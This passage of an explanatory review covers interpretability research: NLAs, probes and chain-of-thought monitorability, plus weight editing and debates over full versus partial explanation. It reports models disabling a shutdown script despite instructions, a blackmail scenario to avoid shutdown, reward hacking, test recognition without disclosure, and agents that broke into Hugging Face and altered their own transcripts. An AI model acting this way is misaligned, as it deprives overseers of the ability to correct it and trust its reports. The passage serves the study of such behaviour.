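NLAs read activations, but how they arrive at a description is itself obscure. They offer representational knowledge at best. The first copy, which writes the description, might also add a plausible inference that the activation doesn't contain. A simple linear probe can't do this as easily.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data, and then found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language. Someone might have guessed this from the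 outputs alone, but the descriptions gave the researchers a specific reason to check the training data.

In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result, and circuit tracing supported this account. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to mislead anyone.

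Researchers using NLAs also found signs that models recognised tests without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Some of the NLAs' descriptions named SWE-bench, and recognising a well-known benchmark is less worrying than suspecting a safety test.

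To get these percentages, the researchers described activations at 50 tokens in each response and counted the response if any one description suggested a test. The percentages don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test, because a mistake in only one description per 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low figure for claude.ai suggests that such mistakes are rare on ordinary text, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

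Other checks support using the measure for comparisons. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote prompts from 11 tests to sound more realistic. The researchers didn't compare NLAs with the obvious black-box alternative of asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They argue that a model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie.

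### How well do NLAs work in an audit?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI auditor investigating the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models.

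A success rate of 12–15% is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The test also suited NLAs in two ways. First, the researchers trained them at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the odd preferences but not the motive behind them, and a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the marking rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

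It is also unclear how much of the NLA's output came from the activations. The NLA's parts started as copies of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the invented study, so the first copy may have supplied some of that knowledge itself. This matters less to an auditor who just wants to find the motive than to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

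The auditor didn't need NLAs when it could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents. It often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, which made the NLAs nearly a distraction. NLAs helped again when the auditor had all the training data, because it tended to search the later stages of training, which didn't contain the documents.

### Invented details

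NLA descriptions often contain false statements. A description of the rabbit poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, included the name of a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more accurate than names and quotations, and a statement that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not fix this.

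An auditor can check a description of the text against the text itself, but there is no such check for a statement about what the model was considering. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with independent methods, as with the faulty training examples behind the Russian replies.

Compute is another limit. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at about 500 tokens per description, would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and agents' transcripts are often longer. An auditor therefore has to choose which parts to examine, probably by reading the transcript first.

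### Probes for cheating

Probes cost far less, so a company could run them on everything a model writes, which can be a lot of text. According to Goodfire, whose probes detect reward hacking, one of Anthropic's investigations of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts.

Goodfire's researchers found a direction associated with cheating by comparing average activations on simple, invented code examples. To see what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test. Another described a system that cheated at drawing maps by hiding information in its own images. These passages have little in common with the code examples except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the direction represents something general.

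They report reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. But their definition is broad, and includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, as well as more obvious cheating.

The natural baseline for a probe is a second LLM that reads the model's written reasoning. Goodfire says its probes catch cases that such monitors miss and also work on data unlike their training examples. That would be useful, but it doesn't mean the probes are better overall. In an invented example, a model cheats in 100 runs. The second LLM catches 80, and the probe catches 70, including ten that the LLM missed. The probe is the worse monitor, but together they catch 90. A fair comparison would allow both monitors the same number of false alarms, since either could catch more cheating by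 flagging more runs.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Whether auditors need NLAs and probes depends partly on how much they can learn from a model's written reasoning. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A common way to monitor an LLM today is to have another LLM read its actions and reasoning.

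Recent evidence suggests that models are getting harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and gives this trend as one reason his team changed its priorities. In AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

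The Mythos 5.2 finding is about what the model can do. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write down its reasoning, which may reveal any misconduct. OpenAI's comparison is closer to what an auditor needs to know because it is about monitorability itself. Models may also get better at controlling what they write. Goodfire notes that some of the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts.

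Good evidence also supports monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. It also found that the leading models it tested were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But an advantage over actions alone doesn't show how written reasoning compares with activations.

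The results from Opus 4.6 suggest that NLAs and the model's own text reveal different things. On 10 of 16 tests, NLAs found signs in more than 5% of responses that the model recognised it was being tested. On seven of those ten, its text never mentioned this. But in a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the NLAs did. The NLAs sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and they missed remarks that any reader of the text would have seen. Even their descriptions of tokens next to those remarks showed no sign that the model recognised the test.

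Written reasoning therefore still seems the better place to start. It covers the whole response, is easy to read, and often contains an explicit reason. Activations become more important when the reasoning is missing or the model might have an incentive to mislead its readers. Pando's results fit this, since honest explanations beat every white-box tool and false ones made the investigator perform slightly worse.

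Developers can also affect how much an auditor learns from the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in some cases, they could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was as capable and easier to monitor, but took more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped.

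Training could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, warns that monitorability may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. One difficult case is process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning as well as good answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that process supervision might make models safer but might also make their written reasoning less useful to monitors. The brief leaves open the possibility that it will still be worthwhile.

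## Has knowledge of internals changed how models are made?

Interpretability research has helped people who train models find harmful training data and has contributed to a few design changes. That is less than one might expect from how often the research is cited. Most of the improvement in language models has come from more computing power, better data, and trial and error.

### What the citations show

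Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tried to measure the influence of interpretability research on the wider study of language models. They built a network of 185,384 papers by following the citations from every paper at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people, nearly all researchers.

Researchers in other areas often cited interpretability papers, but mostly as background. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the field, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. But among outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method.

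Most survey respondents thought progress would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability research. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than others did. Of the five areas the survey asked about, respondents thought LLM engineering benefited least, and 31% said interpretability wasn't important for it.

These figures probably overstate the influence of work on internals, because Mosbach and colleagues also counted papers that analyse how models behave. A study of which worked examples help a model would qualify even if it didn't examine any activations.

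Orgad and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier study, interpret its results as evidence that interpretability's influence has been mainly conceptual. They say that most of the citations don't credit interpretability with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. That share is high for a workshop on that subject, though it doesn't measure influence.

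### Ideas that reached model designs

A citation can show that designers knew about a finding, but not that it changed what they built. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, are a good example. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Maria Perez" appears earlier in a text, the head makes "Perez" more likely after the next "Maria".

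Designers of state-space models then used the idea. These models carry a fixed-size summary through the text instead of attending to every earlier token. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), by Fu, Dao and colleagues, tested whether they could do what an induction head does. Existing state-space models struggled to recall earlier tokens, so the researchers designed a new layer to do it. Gu and Dao used a similar test for Mamba (2023), a state-space model that selects what to keep in its summary based on each token. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba still passed the test on sequences of a million.

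Research on induction heads had a documented influence on Mamba, but Gu and Dao, who designed it, mainly borrowed a test that anyone can run without looking inside a model. Mamba's other main test, copying selected tokens, grew out of older work on recurrent networks and exposed much the same weakness, so Gu and Dao might well have arrived at Mamba without the research on induction heads.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, owes more to interpretability. Its inventors had been using a method that swaps part of an activation vector between two runs to find out what that part represents. In ReFT, training learns what to put there instead. LoReFT, the version that did well in AxBench, changes an activation *h* to

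*h*′ = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*)

*R* picks out a few directions, *Rh* gives the activation's current values along them, and *Wh* + *b* gives the trained replacements. If *h* is (3, 1), *R* picks out the first number and the replacement is 5, the result is (5, 1). LoReFT trains at most a tenth as many numbers as LoRA. However, the serving software has to apply LoReFT's change during every request, whereas a builder can merge LoRA's changes into the weights. Orgad and colleagues count ReFT among the methods inspired by interpretability findings.

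### Screening training data

Interpretability can also help people decide what to train on. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions in activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. They told a model to show the trait, then told it not to, and subtracted the average activations. To screen a set of training examples, they calculated

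shift = average of (*h*ₜ − *h*ₘ) · *v*

where *h*ₜ is the activation on a training answer, *h*ₘ is the activation on the model's own answer to the same prompt, and *v* is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. If the training answers average 3.0 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 1.2, the shift is 1.8, a warning that training may make the model more flattering.

Datasets with a larger shift tended to produce models with more of the trait. In real chat data, the method also caught examples that an LLM judge had missed. The experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so they don't show how well the screening would work on a leading model.

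Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and weights, describes a similar use by Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers studied preference training, which uses examples of better and worse answers. They predicted how it would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader improvements. Ai2 was Goodfire's partner in the work, so its account isn't independent, but the open data make it easier for others to check.

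Another white-box method, the influence function, uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affected a model. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 project that used it to remove harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

In another case, Anthropic found the faulty examples behind Claude's unexpected Russian replies. In all this work, the explanation can be quite incomplete because it only has to direct people to suspicious examples, which they can then read or remove.

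### Rewriting a fact

Weight editing is more ambitious because it changes the model directly instead of through its training data. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for where a model stores facts.

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. The model answered "Seattle".
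2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They restored one saved activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

This is activation patching with a noisy copy of the prompt instead of a second prompt. In GPT-2 XL, middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the subject had a large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject.

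ROME therefore edits an MLP there. It treats the MLP's second matrix, *W*, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the last subject token are the key, *k*, and *Wk* is the value that the MLP adds to the running sum. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME uses gradient descent to find a new value, *v*′, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the same key produces the new value:

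*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

*C* describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it reduces the edit's effect on them.

Here is an example that leaves out *C*. Let *W* have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let the Space Needle's key be (1, 0). Its value is (2, 0), and the new value should be (0, 3). The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1), which gives the Space Needle its new value. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value. But the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the Space Needle's key, so the value of a subject with that key changes from (1.2, 0.8) to (0, 2.6). An edit can damage other facts in this way.

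### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME seemed to be a clear case of an explanation leading to control. The researchers found where the model retrieved facts and edited the weights there. The model then gave the new answer, often even when they reworded the question.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that connection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the noise experiment shows where to edit, editing a fact should work better in layers where restoring activations has a large effect for that fact. They measured this effect and the success of edits for many facts and layers, mainly in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and found almost no correlation. They could often rewrite a fact by editing a layer where restoring activations had little effect. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the noise results did.

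They then tried other versions of the editing task. One, much closer to the original experiment, required the edit to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject. The noise results did help predict success on this version, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

This may happen because the layers add to a running sum. Suppose layer 17 normally adds 4 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that ends up adding 10 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer, even if layer 6 previously had no role in retrieving the Space Needle's location. So a correct explanation of where the model retrieves the fact could still be a poor guide to the best edit.

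So a successful edit is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, and even a good explanation doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. Hase and colleagues' result means that anyone who wants to edit a fact should try several layers and measure how well each edit works. The noise experiment may still be useful for other purposes.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can make thousands of edits by spreading them over several layers. But someone who edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris would also expect it to place the tower in France. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Other researchers found that long series of ROME and MEMIT edits gradually damaged a model and could eventually ruin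 it.

*A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, 2026) describes a system that adds new facts through a separate layer outside the model, without changing the old weights. After 10,000 edits in sequence, the system answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and 98.2% of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Models edited with fine-tuning or LoRA recalled at most 36.3% of the edits, and their perplexity rose above 1,000.

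Those are weak baselines, because a model with a perplexity above 1,000 barely works. It would be more useful to compare the separate layer with a system that looks up each fact and puts it in the prompt. Orgad and colleagues consider targeted repairs to weights one of interpretability's most promising uses, but say such repairs are "not yet fully practical".

### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

OpenAI evidently thinks that studying internals could help it train models. In November 2026, it named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from within the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to the plan, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety.

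Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That counts in its favour here, since the people who receive the findings can change the training. OpenAI's interest also seems serious. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. But the possible price of more than $5 billion reflects what OpenAI hopes to gain, so the findings Goodfire has promised to publish as the work proceeds will be better evidence of whether knowledge of internals changes how models are made.

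### An edit to 0.016% of a model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python, and test its changes on practice problems a limited number of times.

Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) describes how Astra looked for the cause. It wrote four pairs of texts, measured which weights contributed to looping, and tried reducing them. According to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), Astra traced the problem to a single direction that the MLPs of two layers added to the running sum, and subtracted this direction from 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. These were the output weights of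 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19, according to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, where people can run the original and edited models in a browser.

After the edit, each of these neurons can still add its other information to the running sum, but it no longer pushes the model towards looping.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
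| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the gain. Only 7% of the original answers finished within the limit, so the model could hardly have scored much above 7.9%. After the edit, 67% finished. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit let Qwen use mathematical ability it already had. They also tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

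Running the original model with its recommended settings was a much easier way to get most of this improvement. Qwen's makers warn in the model's documentation about loops, and the model comes with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that Carlos Toledo, a researcher who audited the released files, ran the original model with thinking off and other recommended settings. The model scored 44% on MATH-500. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) gives a range of 44–52% for the unedited model with the same token limit.

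Takehi and colleagues used the same settings before and after the edit, so their comparison is a fair test of the edit. But it doesn't show that a builder should edit weights, because someone who had read the documentation could have scored about as well by changing one setting. The edit would be more useful to someone who needs the thinking mode to work.

### Did the edit require understanding?

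Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing. The method is close to ordinary steering, and people already use a similar one to remove refusals from open models.

Astra also did a lot of searching. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the best attempt took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out an outage. Takehi and colleagues allowed 50 test requests, and each could cover hundreds of examples.

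More testing didn't always help. With 25 requests, Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%, and the edited model scored 39.9% on IFEval, below the 49.0% that another edit achieved with ten requests. Maier points out that there was only one attempt at each budget, so nobody knows how much a second attempt would differ, and some of the 48.1% could be luck.

But blind search is unlikely to have found the edit. Qwen's 24 layers make 276 possible pairs, too many to test with 50 requests, and Astra would also have had to choose the neurons and the direction. Comparing looping text with normal text must have narrowed the possibilities a great deal, and testing then identified an edit that worked.

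Astra mostly needed representational knowledge. It identified a direction linked to looping and the components that wrote it, without explaining why training had produced that direction or how the model comes to repeat itself. The improvement on IFEval, which isn't a mathematics test, suggests that the direction represents something fairly general about looping. Maier notes that nobody has compared the edit with a direction found by standard interpretability tools. A test with random directions of the same size would also help.

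Takehi and colleagues claim more broadly that leading LLMs can read and write weights directly. Willison (2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*) thinks we should judge reading raw weights without tools separately from editing a model with code. Without tools, Astra named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. But Goedecke points out that the inputs had labels such as "agent", and that most of the games are easy to recognise from a simple map of the largest weights.

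Astra repaired a small network that controlled a car in a game. The car had to back up before jumping over a ramp, and the network had failed in all 256 trials. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights without using any tools, the network succeeded in all 1,024 trials. But Astra failed all four times when it had to identify a flattering language model from weights alone, and that failure is more relevant to people who train language models than the success with games. When Astra could also see attention patterns on texts it had chosen, it succeeded three times out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

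### The gains from scale and data

The usual ways of improving models, however, have a very strong record. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes its models' improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and changed the architecture only slightly.

Research that changed how laboratories train models often had nothing to do with internals. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured how well each predicted new text. This did not require knowing what the models' neurons represented. They concluded that developers were making models too large for the amount of data they used. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed the 280-billion-weight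 Gopher, although the two took about the same computing power to train.

Orgad and colleagues agree that improvements still come largely through trial and error, but they object that this process is inefficient and that a change that works in one setting may fail in another. Interpretability could save money by ruling out unpromising designs before anyone trains them. This is plausible, but the closest thing to an example here is the induction-head case, which relied on a behavioural test.

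The published record may understate what laboratories have gained from studying internals, because companies don't publish most of their training decisions. Outsiders only know that studying internals helped trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty data because Anthropic reported it. A laboratory that used similar tools when deciding to abandon a bad training run might never mention it.

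## Should researchers seek a full explanation, or only enough to solve a problem?

The most useful results from studying models' internals have come from partial knowledge. Anthropic traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training examples without explaining how the model chooses a language, and Astra reduced a small model's looping without explaining how the loops arise. Some researchers think the field should aim for more results like these. Others expect partial knowledge to fail in the most dangerous cases, or want a full explanation for its own sake. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to work towards full explanations but have now publicly given priority to other work.

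### Predicting a system without knowing its parts

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that we can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementational level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr used the example of a cash register, which adds up prices. It might add in decimal or binary, and its parts might be gears or electronics. A shopkeeper who knows that it adds can predict the totals without knowing either of those details.

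The Dallas prompt also fits this scheme. The model has to continue a text plausibly, and "Austin" is the most plausible continuation. It reaches "Austin" through an intermediate step, Texas, and also through a shortcut that skips that step. Strictly speaking, computer chips carry this out, but the neurons, attention heads and weights are a more useful comparison. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* uses Marr's levels to organise research on LLMs.

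The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned with prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that it works as its designer intended, which lets them predict when an alarm clock will ring without having to open it. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and goals. During a game, nobody could work out a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its chips, but a player can expect it to take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win.

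These shortcuts sometimes fail. A broken alarm clock doesn't do what its designer intended, so its owner may have to open it. The intentional stance fails when the system doesn't act rationally or when people are wrong about its goals.

For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers under harm pressure, it seemed, from the intentional stance, to be misleading the user on purpose. Researchers needed evidence about its internal mechanism to trace the errors to refusal instead.

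Predictions based on behaviour can also fail without warning. For example, two calculators might add whole numbers in different ways. One adds digit by digit and carries, while the other looks up the answer in a stored table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Someone who had tested all 10,000 sums would have seen identical answers and might expect both calculators to add 100 + 100 correctly, but the second would fail. Looking inside it would immediately reveal this limit, as would testing a larger number, if anyone thought to try one. Someone who never adds numbers above 99 doesn't need to do either.

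### When complete data aren't enough

Knowing about every part of a system doesn't guarantee an explanation of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers already understood. An earlier project had mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope photographs of the silicon. A simulation then gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

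Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. They could run any experiment they liked and repeat it exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked which of three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games. Transistors do small jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and one game might depend on a job that another doesn't need. But a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but that result could easily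 be mistaken for an explanation of what they did.

Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled brightness. Probes can similarly mislead by detecting information that a model doesn't use. Another method picked out patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. These patterns were real, but the researchers could recognise them because they already knew how the chip worked.

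Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form units such as adders, and these units carry out a program. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording warned that neuroscientists might fail to understand the brain even with far more data, because their methods might not turn the data into an explanation. They recommended first trying such methods on systems that people already understand. Pando's planted rules allow this kind of test on language models.

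The warning applies to interpretability because its researchers also have complete data and can repeat any experiment. But a chip and a trained network differ in many ways, and Jonas and Kording mostly applied standard analyses instead of forming a theory and designing experiments to test it. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could have given it chosen numbers and checked the results. Goel and colleagues came closer to this when they steered Claude to test their account of harm pressure.

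*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar warning from a 2009 study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will produce about ten false alarms even when there is no real effect.

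According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. These explanations can't describe anything the networks have learned, because the networks haven't been trained. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives. They also recommend asking whether the data could single out one explanation.

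What counts as an explanation is partly a philosophical question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers should help the field clarify its concepts and methods as the work goes on.

### Reliable inspection and complex systems

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made an influential case for studying models' internals in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that nobody knows in detail why a model makes the choices it does, so people struggle to rule out harmful behaviour they haven't seen. They find jailbreaks only by trying them, and questioning a deceptive model is as unreliable as asking people whether they are terrorists. He added that some uses of AI, such as deciding on mortgages, legally require an explanation.

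Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would try to fix a problem, then scan the model again. He said he would "bet strongly" that this would be possible within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He wanted companies to invest more in interpretability and disclose how they used it in testing, but thought it was too early for laws to require scans. He also supported limits on exports of AI chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two might allow time for interpretability to catch up.

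Such a check-up wouldn't require a full explanation, just as doctors can find a tumour without a complete theory of the body. It would have to be reliable, which is hard to establish when most of the model is unexplored. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the team had found at most about 3% of them. He also accepted that a complete list of features and circuits would leave open the question of how to use them. As evidence on that question, he cited an auditing game in which some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools.

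Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied the following month that the whole approach mistakenly assumed that complex systems can be reduced to simple mechanisms. The behaviour of systems such as brains and the weather comes from a huge number of interactions, they argued, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out a great deal. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by following each molecule. They recommended working from the top down, by looking for patterns across many activations that correspond to properties such as honesty, an approach Hendrycks had helped to develop. The persona vectors that researchers use to screen training data are a related method.

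Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, while a 300-page book contains about 600 kilobytes of text, so a book that explained everything about the model would have to be about 27,000 times smaller than the model. A full explanation may still be possible, because many of the weights might store facts that could go in an appendix, and nobody would need to read the whole explanation. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and engineers can work with it because most of them belong to repeated units with clear connections. Researchers have yet to find out whether training produces a similar organisation in language models.

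The weather comparison also supports the argument less than it seems to. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their computers solve physical equations for air, heat and moisture, which is mechanistic knowledge at a coarser scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a good case against trying to explain every weight, but researchers might still find useful mechanisms among larger parts.

### Trying simple methods first

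Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a July 2025 interview, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had come to see the field as having a "high chance of medium big deal" instead of a "low chance of incredibly big deal". Wiblin's summary of the interview says that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead", because companies will deploy very capable AI before anyone can overcome the technical obstacles.

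That December, Nanda and seven colleagues explained the team's new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a "proxy task", a test on today's models that can show progress towards that goal. For example, the goal might be to expose a model that is secretly working against its users, and the task might be an auditing game. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

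The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. In 2024, the researchers mostly tried to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, without knowing what an improvement meant in practice. They learned much more from practical tests such as the one on harmful requests.

An investigation of models that resist being switched off shows the method working well. A model solving a series of maths problems on a computer was told that the computer would shut down before the model finished. The model could prevent this by disabling a script. Models sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

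The researchers read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was trying to finish the maths and was unsure which of its two conflicting instructions mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that the resistance also disappeared when the researchers said another model would finish the problems. They ended their investigation there, without using any white-box method.

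In Dennett's terms, DeepMind's researchers stayed with the intentional stance and corrected their guess about the model's goal. They tested the new guess by changing the prompt rather than simply trusting the written reasoning. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion about priorities may not explain every case. DeepMind's researchers couldn't investigate further because those models are closed.

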